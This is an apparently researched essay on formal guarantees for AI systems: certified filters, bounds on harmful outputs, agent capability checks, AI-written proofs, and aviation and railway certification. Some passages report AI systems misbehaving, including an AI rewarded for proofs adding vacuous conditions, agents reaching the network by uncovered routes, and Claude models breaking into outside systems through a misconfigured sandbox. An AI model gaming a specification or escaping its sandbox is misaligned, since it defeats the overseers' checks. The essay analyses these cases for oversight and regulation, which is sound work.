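Suppose a filter judges many copies of a 50-word message, each showing only five of the words, and adopts the majority verdict. It judges 65% of the copies harmful. An attacker who changes one word affects only the 10% of copies that show it, so at least 55% are still judged harmful and the verdict stays the same. Changing two words could affect about 19% of the copies and reduce the harmful share to 46%, so the guarantee covers only one changed word.

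*CluCERT* (2025) adapts smoothing to synonym attacks, using a dictionary and a measure of word similarity to choose replacements. Such guarantees apply to the whole voting procedure, so a company that sold the model without the vote could not rely on them. They also hold only with high confidence, because the company must estimate the vote from a sample of copies.

### Certificates for prompts

Wadhwa and colleagues' tool, BEAVER, calculates limits on the probability that a model's answer to one prompt will pass a fixed check. It explores the most likely continuations first and keeps a running total. If the answers found so far that pass account for 55% of the total probability, those that fail account for 15%, and the remaining 30% is unexplored, then the chance of passing is between 55% and 85%. These limits are certain because they don't depend on a random sample, and they tighten as the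 search continues.

The researchers tested five open-weight models (anyone can download their weights) with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. They called a prompt "risky" if the chance of passing was below 90% and "safe" otherwise, so a "safe" prompt could still produce a bad answer up to one time in ten. Of 300 prompts designed to elicit toxic text, BEAVER proved that 279 were risky and one was safe for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model. It left the other 20 undecided.

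The limits apply only to answers of up to 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, and to one setting for how the software picks tokens. Longer answers have too many possible continuations. A developer or regulator also needs the model's exact probabilities, which companies that sell access online usually don't provide in full.

Nazeri and colleagues' method gives only a lower limit on the chance of a harmful answer, so it can show that a model is unsafe but can't show that it is safe. For the Wi-Fi prompt, the highest lower limit was about four in 100 million. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation could only show that the chance was below about 9%.

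BEAVER can also support a claim about a whole collection of prompts by checking a random sample of them. The collection for the Enron test combined requests for addresses with instructions meant to make a model misbehave. For each of the five models, with 95% confidence, at least 42% of these prompts had more than a 10% chance of producing a listed address. This is a strong result, but it sets a minimum on how often the models are at risk of failing, and a regulator deciding whether to approve a product would want a maximum.

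*Lumos* (2025) provides a language for describing collections of prompts, including ones that test for bias by changing a detail about a person. Its examples sample 200 or 1,000 prompts and report an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. If a model has no failures on 200 prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

Developers can also mislead themselves by trying many versions of a system and certifying the best. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses this for language models that screen messages by dividing the permitted chance of a wrong certificate by the number of sets of instructions the developer tried. If a model caught all 1,000 malicious test messages, then at 95% confidence the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 0.3% if the developer had tried one set of instructions and about 0.7% if the developer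 had tried 50. Like any bound from testing, both limits assume that future malicious messages resemble the test messages.

Long conversations weaken guarantees further. If each reply has at least a 99% chance of being safe given what came before, the guaranteed chance that all 50 replies in a conversation are safe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gets better lower limits by sorting the stages of a conversation into types and bounding each type separately. In tests on six language models, measured safety was higher than the certified limits. The method must assume that its types describe how real conversations develop.

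### Output formats and tools

Software can guarantee the format of a language model's answer by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the format's rules. This works for a model of any size, provided that the software is correct and the answer doesn't reach its maximum length before it is complete. A bank could use this to ensure that a credit model always returns a complete record with "approved" or "rejected" in the right place, although the decision could still be wrong.

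*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses a statistical method that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit by letting a model decline to answer. For output in JSON, a common data format, the method could certify models that never declined. But for open factual questions with an error rate of about 80%, it could not certify any model, even with a permitted error rate of 20%. Such certificates also assume that new questions resemble those used to set up the method.

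Limits on an agent's tools are closer to what a safety regulator might want. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, considers packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each package declares the capabilities it may use, such as reading files or sending data over a network. The property to prove is

Π(τ) ⊆ D,

where τ is the record of a session, Π(τ) is the set of capabilities that appear in it, and D is the declared set.

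Metere treats the model as an adversary that may request anything, rather than trying to verify it. One program analyses the scripts to find the most they could do, and another rejects any request from the model for an undeclared capability. A third looks for violations in short sequences of requests. With ten declared capabilities and an eleventh symbol for everything else, there are about 214 million (11⁸) sequences of eight requests, few enough for a computer to check. Metere demonstrated the method on a sample package.

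The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it would apply equally to GPT-2 and to the most capable model on sale. But it requires the surrounding software to intercept every tool call, and it fails if an agent finds another route to the network. The declared capabilities are also broad. An agent permitted to send email could send the payroll to a stranger without exceeding them, unless someone had also specified who may receive what.

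### Properties a regulator might want

| Property | Does a formula exist? | Has anyone proved it at scale? |
|---|---|---|
| No discrimination | Only for particular comparisons, such as "changing the applicant's sex does not change the answer". Someone must choose which comparisons count | No general proof. *Lumos* supports statistical certificates for chosen collections of prompts |
| No dangerous advice | No. Word lists and classifiers serve as substitutes | No. Wadhwa and colleagues bounded the chance of failing a toxicity classifier for models with up to 70 billion parameters, one prompt at a time and for short answers |
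| No disclosure of listed personal data | Yes: the answer contains no item on the list | Not for all prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues showed that five models often fail on adversarial prompts |
| No unauthorised action | Yes, once someone lists the permitted actions: the system carries out no others | Not for a large deployed agent. Metere demonstrated a method on a sample package that works with any model, if the software intercepts every tool call |

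## AI-written proofs for the software around a model

A barrier around an agent is only as reliable as the code that enforces it. That code is ordinary software, as are the programs that protect a model's weights, run the model for customers and install its updates. Engineers have long been able to prove properties of such software, but they seldom did because the work was so slow. In 2026, AI systems began to write these proofs in large numbers.

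That October, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published proofs about 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Anthropic's Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, which a proof checker accepted. Formal verification used to take years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that this is no longer true.

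### How a test becomes a theorem

The project started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz. OSS-Fuzz looks for bugs in open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes. A small test program passes each input to the library. Each test program uses one entry point, a place where outside data enters the library, and the project covers 239 entry points.

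For each entry point, the theorem has the form

for every input b smaller than 64 MB, running program P on b ends in a normal exit.

A normal exit means the program finishes without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A memory-safety error is, for example, writing outside the memory that the program reserved. An assertion is a check that a programmer has put in the code. Fuzzing checks for a normal exit on one input at a time, and the number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

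The route from test to theorem has five steps:

1. A compiler turns the test program and the library into a single file of machine code (a binary) for RISC-V, an open processor design.
2. A mathematical model states what each RISC-V instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. Another model states how Linux responds when the program asks it for something, such as more memory.
3. Software converts the fuzz test into a formal specification. The required result is still a normal exit, but a variable that stands for any permitted input replaces the individual test input.
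4. Claude writes a proof that the binary meets this specification.
5. The proof checker, Rocq, confirms every step or rejects the proof. If the theorem is false, no proof will pass, and the place where the attempt gets stuck can reveal the bug.

A made-up example shows what Claude has to prove. Suppose a program reads a number n from the first four bytes of a file, reserves n + 16 bytes of memory and writes n bytes there. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers go back to zero after 4,294,967,295. For the 16 largest values of n, the program therefore reserves between 0 and 15 bytes and then writes about four billion. A random file would trigger this about once in 268 million tries. (Real fuzzers try extreme values on purpose and would probably find this bug, but they have more trouble with one that needs several unusual values at once.)

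Proving the theorem requires showing that n bytes always fit in the reserved block, and for those 16 values they don't. One fix is to reject any file in which n is larger than the file size. Since the theorem covers only files smaller than 64 MB, n is then at most about 67 million, so n + 16 can't wrap round to zero. The program writes one byte at a time, so the rest of the proof is by induction. If the first k bytes landed inside the block and k is less than n, the next byte does too. The proof doesn't cover a file of four gigabytes, in which n could again be large enough to cause the error.

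Real proofs are far longer because they deal with individual machine instructions. Claude wrote about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had not caught, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files.

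A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. If an access-control library lets a stranger download a model's weights and then exits normally, the no-crash theorem still holds. A program that ignored its input and stopped immediately would also satisfy the theorem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

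Proving that a program has no logic bugs requires a specification of what the program should do. Claude wrote one such proof for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method. According to OpenNET, the proof shows that the code conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines the zlib format. Few programs have such a precise specification.

In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google reported in *AlphaProof Code* proofs of several security properties for the unmodified machine code of the encryption in the messaging app Signal. One of them, forward secrecy, means that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. This is much closer to what a user wants from Signal than a guarantee that it won't crash.

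### Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines

seL4, a small operating-system core, is the standard example of how much work formal verification used to take. Its developers needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 10,000 lines of proof per person per year. At that rate, 180 million lines of proof would take 18,000 person-years.

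The comparison exaggerates the gain. The seL4 team proved that the code does exactly what its specification requires, which is much harder than proving it doesn't crash. People also write shorter proofs than Claude does. Still, no company would have paid experts to verify 123 free libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes formal verification as having been "too expensive for almost everyone".

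Volunteers and companies wrote formal conditions by hand for individual functions in the standard library of the programming language Rust. Progress levelled off around October 2025 with only a small fraction of the library covered, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*. Engineers at Amazon then built a tool that lists every eligible function and automatically sets up a verification problem for each one, with inputs that stand for any possible value.

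Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI is well suited to writing proofs because the proof checker rejects any that are wrong. There is no such safeguard when a language model summarises a company's safety records.

The checker also addresses an objection from the 1970s. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading, discussing and using it, and that nobody would do this for long, tedious proofs about programs. They were right that people would not read such proofs. Claude's proofs would take 17 years to read at one line per second for eight hours a day, but a program can now check them instead.

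*The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) attributes the renewed interest in formal verification mainly to AI coding. Programmers understand less of a program when an AI agent wrote it, so they need another reason to trust it. The same agents also make proofs easier to produce. Both reasons apply to AI companies, which increasingly use AI to write their own code.

### RISC-V, one thread and two entry points per library

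Claude's proofs concern programs compiled for RISC-V, while most servers use x86 or ARM processors, but proofs now exist for code on both. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V. Chaudhuri and colleagues' proofs about Signal concern 64-bit ARM code.

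Other limits matter more for the software around a language model. The proofs cover single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time. A server that answers thousands of customers does many things at once, and some of its worst bugs occur only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. The proofs also leave out hardware faults and dynamic linking, in which a program loads other code as it starts or runs. They represent Linux only as a model, so a bug in the real Linux could still let an attacker in.

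Coverage is also thin, with 239 entry points across 123 libraries, an average of about two per library. An application gets no guarantee for calls that the test program never makes, or for any calls if the application sets up the library differently. Saying that Claude verified libexpat would therefore overstate the result.

Working on machine code has the advantage, though, that the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a different version of zlib, which its developers had verified in the Lean language. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. The proof about zlib was still valid, but it didn't cover the runtime. A proof about the finished binary has to cover all the code inside it.

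### Writing the right theorem

As proofs become easier to produce, critics object that the difficulty has moved to the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue this in the most detail in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification and benefits if customers believe they still need experts, but they support the argument with published experiments.

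An AI-written formal description of a program may not match the program's code. When researchers asked Claude to describe etcd, a database that keeps copies of data consistent across several machines, it nearly reproduced the appendix of the research paper on the method etcd uses. The description passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's actual code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real program.

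The theorem may also fail to express what people meant. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark in which AI systems translated ordinary mathematics into formal statements. The original statement, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, was deliberately wrong (the correct answer is 45). One system translated it faithfully except that it required x to be a non-negative whole number. No such number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, a claim about every x that meets an impossible condition is automatically true, so the false statement became provable.

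The same thing could happen in a company's safety evidence. A developer might prove that its sandbox blocks every outside connection "when strict mode is on", and then run the sandbox with strict mode off. The proof would still pass any checker. An AI rewarded for finished proofs has a reason to add such conditions, and so does a company that needs a certificate.

Asking another AI to review the specification helps only partly. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI-written specifications left out assumptions, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the field, but says in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that hearing a system is "formally verified" gives him little confidence in it, because people use the phrase for many different things.

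The simplest of several replies is to prove modest properties. "No crash" is easy to state and is the same for all 239 entry points, so people need to examine only one kind of theorem. The theorem refers directly to the machine code, so no AI has to describe the program in another language, which avoids the problem that arose with etcd. However, the theorem does not rule out logic bugs.

For more ambitious properties, people can concentrate on reading the specification. In the Signal project, a person guides the AI agent that writes the specifications. Other agents then search for proofs, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean checks it against the approved specification, so those agents can't quietly weaken the theorem. The resulting 6.5 million or so lines of proof depend on 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. That is only 0.4% of the length of the proof, but it is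 still a lot for a regulator's staff to read, even if they could reuse the processor model.

In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human work went into statements and definitions, which needed careful review over dozens of rounds. Reviewing a complete cryptographic protocol can mean reading a thousand lines, but the company found this much easier than checking every argument in the original research paper by hand.

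Testing can also catch mistakes in a specification. Python's rules exist mainly as a manual and a program called CPython, so before anyone can prove that another program follows them, someone must put them into mathematics. As part of the same project, Anthropic's team had AI generate an interpreter for part of Python and prove that it follows a formal account of CPython's behaviour. They then ran the interpreter and CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were known edge cases. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the formal account is right, and a regulator could ask for the same kind of comparison.

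These replies reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Someone who had to judge a safety claim by reading a whole program can now read the specification instead, and use the time saved to check whether it states the right requirements.

### What a regulator could ask for

People can define precisely what much of the software around a model should do. Amazon already uses formal verification for Cedar, an engine that decides whether a user may carry out an action. Verified Software's *AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?* lists Cedar as a production system. The table gives properties that a regulator could plausibly specify for an AI developer.

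| Component | Possible property | What the proof would not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Access control for model weights | Nobody can read the weights unless a current rule permits it | Bad rules, stolen passwords and bribed staff |
| Sandbox for testing agents | The agent's programs can connect only to addresses on a list | A mistake in the list, or flaws in the hardware |
| Inference server, which runs the model for customers | One customer's messages never enter another customer's session | Whether the model's answers are safe |
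| Update mechanism | A machine installs only versions signed with the developer's key | A stolen key, or a dangerous model that the developer signed |

This table omits the behaviour of the weights because most of what people worry about has no specification. A fully verified inference server would still deliver instructions for making a pathogen if the model produced them. For AI systems themselves, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, presents a proof that builds on Kurt Gödel's logic as support for monitoring the systems continuously and updating their defences, rather than expecting to secure them once.

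For the software around a model, AI-written proofs weaken the argument that any legal requirement for formal proofs would amount to a ban. They also make such a requirement easier to enforce. An inspector would only have to run the proof checker, read the specification and confirm that the binary on the company's machines is identical to the one in the proof. This comparison is simple because the theorem is about the binary itself.

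The company would need a new proof whenever it changed the program. Developers update their software often, and waiting for human experts to write each proof could have delayed every release by months. If AI can adapt an old proof to a new version, the delay could be short enough for a regulator to require a valid proof for every release. The specification would stay the same unless the program's purpose changed, so officials would not have to review it each time.

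The company shouldn't be allowed to choose the theorem after seeing what its AI can prove. The EU AI Act already requires providers to set their test thresholds in advance, and a regulator could similarly approve specifications before the proof work begins. The regulator would also have to check which settings the theorem assumes. In 2026, a misconfiguration connected Anthropic's supposedly isolated test environments to the internet, and Claude models broke into outside systems. A proof about the sandbox's code would not have prevented this if it did not model the network settings.

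Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, cites break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a reason for public, standardised testing tools that include formal reasoning checks. Taylor, who set up the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, mostly uses "verification" to mean testing against safety benchmarks, so his proposal would combine proof with other evidence. This is sensible because the model and the software around it need such different treatment.

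In June 2026, the research organisation RAND published a survey of formal methods experts by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the survey examined whether these methods "could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs". Proofs that take less work to write make this more likely, but they don't make anyone adopt verified code. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor expects the size of large projects and organisational inertia to remain obstacles for some time, even with better AI, and suggests two kinds of investment: an ambitious attempt to make AI capable of verifying projects with more than a million lines of code, and a safer effort to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a concrete plan for getting people to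 use them.

A regulator would do well to require proofs first for the code that decides who may read the weights or whether an update carries a valid signature. This code can be short and change rarely, and a single fault in it could expose the whole model. An inference server is larger, changes often and handles many requests at once, so it runs into the limits of the 2026 proofs. If a rule required proofs for both by the same date, companies would probably meet the deadline by proving a weaker theorem about the server.

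## Aviation: formal methods as an accepted way to comply

Aviation regulators have accepted formal proof as evidence about conventional software for more than a decade. Manufacturers can use it in place of some tests but don't have to. For neural networks, regulators are still deciding what evidence to accept, and formal methods are one candidate.

### From a safety target to a line of code

Binding rules in Europe and the United States require catastrophic failures of large aeroplanes to be "extremely improbable". Under official guidance, this means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Testing alone can't show that a system is this safe, because it would require about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, of testing without a failure. Regulators therefore also examine how a company developed its software.

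The accepted way to do this is to follow DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011. An international committee wrote it, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then recognised it as a means of compliance (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). The standard grades software by the worst effect of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for level D.

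Many of these objectives concern traceability, which means that every piece of code exists because of a written requirement. Suppose a function limits a rudder command to between −30 and 30 degrees. It needs one line for commands above 30, one for commands below −30 and one that passes everything else through. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests ran. If a programmer had left in a fourth line that returned zero whenever the command was exactly 17, the tests would probably not run it, and engineers would see that in the coverage report.

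DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, lets formal analysis replace some of this testing. A proof that the rudder function returns the right value for every possible command would expose the fault at 17 directly. The supplement sets several conditions:

- The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning.
- The applicant must justify that the method is sound and that its assumptions hold.
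- If the proof concerns source code, the applicant must show that the property survives compilation.
- If the proof replaces structural coverage, the requirements must be complete, so that they specify an output for every input condition.
- Some tests must still run on the real hardware.

Airbus used proof in this way before DO-333 existed. For some of the A380's critical software, engineers wrote a formal specification for each function and used a tool called Caveat to prove that the code met it. These proofs replaced the tests of individual functions, but Airbus still tested the assembled software.

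### One test, full coverage

Two ReLUs can compute the rudder function. For a command x, the formula ReLU(x + 30) − ReLU(x − 30) − 30 gives −30 when x is below −30, 30 when x is above 30, and x itself in between. A trained network would do something similar with thousands of weights, and a few of them could produce a wrong answer when x is near 17.

Structural coverage wouldn't reveal this fault, because the network has no separate line for it. The program performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Traceability fails too. Nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves, since training set all the weights together. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calls the traceability objectives "irrelevant" for such models. (Cofer works at Collins Aerospace,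 an avionics maker, and is also one of Bezzecchi's co-authors.)

A verifier can prove a property of a network, but DO-333 doesn't solve the problem by itself because its condition about complete requirements is hard to meet. Companies often use a network because they have examples but can't write down the right output for every input.

### Learning assurance

EASA calls its approach "learning assurance", meaning the planned steps that give adequate confidence that a developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and handle new or disturbed inputs.

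Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and the matching tests going up the other. EASA adds a second V for collecting data, training the model and verifying it, which makes a W. In its concept papers, which are guidance for early applicants, it asks a company to do the following, among other things:

- define the conditions in which the model will operate, and show that the data represent them
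- measure performance on data that played no part in training
- put a number on how much worse the model could do on new inputs than on the data it has seen
- show that the model is stable under small changes and robust in unusual conditions
- show that moving the model from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware doesn't degrade it.

The last item matters for proofs as well, because rounding can differ between machines.

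At first, EASA will accept only models that the developer trains on labelled examples before installation and that don't keep learning in service. It also won't initially accept machine learning in components at levels A or B. A company can't avoid this restriction by arguing that the network is only a small part of a larger system, because the network must meet all the requirements of its own assigned level.

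### ForMuLA: how long will a bearing last?

EASA and Collins ran a project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance) to test whether proofs could meet some of these objectives, and published their report in April 2023. The test component was a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing from measurements taken over time. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so a wrong answer doesn't directly affect an aircraft in flight.

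Collins also submitted three networks of this kind to the yearly verification contest. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the networks have between 5,500 and 28,000 neurons, or roughly 18 to 93 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Between two and 200 inputs vary in each query, and the queries cover three kinds of property.

| Property | What it requires | Range in the contest |
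|---|---|---|
| Robustness | A limited change in some measurements changes the estimate by no more than a set amount | 2 to 16 measurements change by 5% to 40% |
| Monotonicity | The estimate moves in the expected direction as measurements shift, for example falling as signs of wear increase | Shifts of 5% to 20% |
| If-then rule | Measurements within given ranges produce an estimate within an expected range | Several rules, with wider and narrower ranges |

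If f(x) is the estimate for measurements x, robustness around one set of measurements means that

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for every measurement i implies |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε,

where δᵢ is the permitted change in measurement i (zero for those that stay fixed) and ε is the largest acceptable change in the estimate.

These properties avoid part of the specification problem. An engineer can say that more wear shouldn't lead to a longer estimate, even though nobody can state the exact life of every bearing. The properties don't make the estimate accurate, though. A network that output "100 hours" for every bearing would be perfectly robust, and its estimate would never rise with wear. Accuracy tests would catch it, as would if-then rules that required different outputs for new and worn bearings.

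Engineers would like to prove robustness and monotonicity over the whole range of operating conditions. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) replace each of these global properties with many local ones, each covering a small region around a point in the test data. They calculate bounds on the network's output and also use simulations to look for counterexamples.

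How much of the input space local proofs cover depends on the number of inputs. Suppose each proof allows every input to vary by 5% of its range in either direction, and so covers a tenth of each range. With two inputs, 100 such proofs could cover every case. With 16 inputs, it would take 10¹⁶. The proofs then cover only a sample of small regions, which is better than a sample of points but leaves most of the space unexamined. Kirov and colleagues leave it to future work to calculate how far the local results can stand in for the global property.

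EASA concludes that formal methods can assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for a set of "key certification objectives". Its summary describes the demonstrations as concrete evidence but doesn't state how many properties the tools proved or left undecided. The summary lists scalability as the main challenge, especially for models with many inputs. EASA's announcement of the report went further, describing some formal approaches as "efficient means of compliance" for objectives in its concept paper.

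Collins had a commercial interest in this conclusion. Cofer's slides on the project list "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" as one of its aims. But EASA took part in the work and published its limits as well as its successes. The bearing networks also remain available for others to test, and Ladner and colleagues still included them in the 2026 contest.

A separate study in Cofer's slides shows why an aviation regulator might want this kind of analysis. Collins and Boeing researchers used the Marabou verifier to check a collision avoidance network. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction and dangerously close, at less than 2,750 metres. They also found that the aircraft does not always turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, an unintended behaviour that structural coverage could not have revealed.

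### What MLEAP added

ForMuLA's findings fed into a broader two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), which EASA had launched in May 2022 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. MLEAP covered data quality and performance on new inputs as well as robustness. The teams worked on three applications: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and ACAS Xu.

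In *MLEAP*, the summary of the final report from May 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues write that their experiments allowed them to "verify and expand" the ForMuLA findings. Most of the robustness and stability properties that current technology can verify are local. Global proofs are possible only in some cases with few inputs, which fits the results on ACAS Xu and on small controllers. Most of the tools are still academic, although a few industrial ones have appeared.

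The project also compares formal methods with statistical ones. Both are suitable for assessing the stability of a trained model. Only formal methods can settle whether a system could ever reach a dangerous state, because sampling can't give a strong enough guarantee. Statistical methods are better for measuring bias and for examining the training algorithm, which is probably too large to verify. These ratings are a preliminary judgement rather than a result of the experiments. Numalis sells a verification tool and edits the ISO/IEC 24029 standards on neural network robustness, so it benefits if regulators accept formal methods. Even so, the project recommends combining techniques rather than relying on proof alone.

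The results were weaker for EASA's requirement that applicants quantify performance on new inputs. The mathematical bounds could be precise enough to suggest that test performance would carry over for moderately sized networks, but they were inconclusive for deep ones. A company might therefore be able to prove that its damage detector is stable under small changes to each of a thousand photographs, yet have no useful bound on how often it will miss dents in new photographs.

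### Rules and standards still in preparation

The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which requires the EU to take them into account when it writes aviation rules on AI. EASA began this work with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The notice proposes detailed specifications for "AI trustworthiness", along with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment.

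This first proposal is a general framework. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the agency as "moving toward domain-specific requirements". Meanwhile, EASA handles early applications one at a time, setting special conditions based on its concept papers.

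The industry standard for machine learning in aviation is behind schedule. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, has been working on it since 2019. The document, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Guidance with worked use cases is due in mid-2027.

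The first edition will cover only models that don't learn in service, and only up to level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on levels A and B, and that EASA worries the standard will arrive too late to support its rules. If the standard is late, EASA may have to rely on its own guidance at first, and companies that sell on both sides of the Atlantic may have to prepare two sets of evidence.

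### The American approach

The FAA started from individual products instead of a general framework. A company proposes a system, then agrees with the FAA on what evidence will show compliance, and the agreement is recorded in a document called an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the first notable case, a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. The function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice.

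Collins described the network, its operating conditions and its training data, and supplied test results on accuracy and reliability. The FAA approved an issue paper that accepts this kind of evidence for the function. The account mentions no formal proof, and at level D there was little reason to demand one. The approval shows that the FAA can approve a neural network under its existing process, but it is weak evidence of how the FAA would treat a network that could cause an accident.

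The FAA has also criticised the draft standard for concentrating on the development process instead of the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for the model's precision, expected error and sensitivity to input changes, among other characteristics, and show that the deployed system meets them. Because a verifier can bound this sensitivity, the FAA's approach may suit formal proof better than a process-based standard would, even though the agency has said less about formal methods than EASA.

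### When permission could become a practical requirement

Neither regulator requires formal methods for aviation software. DO-333 permits them for conventional code, under the conditions described above. For neural networks, Bezzecchi and colleagues say only that EASA and its partners are exploring formal methods as a means of compliance. ForMuLA doesn't recommend particular methods or tools. The committee behind ED-324 has discussed the use of formal methods in the draft standard, and EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) announced a video on the subject, with Cofer among the speakers.

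Applicants could have fewer methods to choose from for more critical systems. Cofer suggests that regulators could accept simple networks even at level A if the applicant justifies the claim that they have no unintended behaviour. He names three ways to do this: formal methods, traditional mathematical reasoning, or extremely dense training and test data.

Dense testing becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Testing every combination of 100 values per input takes 10 billion tests for a network with five inputs, which a computer running a million tests per second would finish in under three hours. With ten inputs, it would take about three million years, and the tests still wouldn't guarantee how the network behaves between the tested values. Under Cofer's proposal, a company with a ten-input network would in practice need some mathematical argument, although no rule would explicitly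 require one. EASA doesn't yet accept networks at levels A and B, so for now the proposal applies to systems that no company can certify in Europe.

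## Railway signalling and security certification: rules that call for formal methods

Aviation regulators accept formal proof without requiring it, but rules for railways and security products go further. The European standard for railway software "highly recommends" formal proof for the most critical components, though a supplier can meet the standard without proving anything. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, requires formal models at its top levels, but a company can usually aim for a lower level. On the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, the best-known railway case, the requirement to use formal methods came from the customer's contract.

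### What "highly recommended" means

Railway engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. According to LDRA, which sells software testing tools, they start from a hazard, decide how often they can tolerate it, and work out how often each function involved may fail. At SIL 4, dangerous failures of a function must occur less than once in 100 million hours. A fifth category, Basic Integrity, covers less critical software.

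CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), known as EN 50716, sets out how to develop software at each level. It replaces EN 50128, which national standards bodies had to withdraw by 30 October 2026. The tables in EN 50716 grade dozens of techniques, including the following.

| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of a component | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
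| Static analysis of a component | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Testing of a component | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Measuring how much code the tests cover | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
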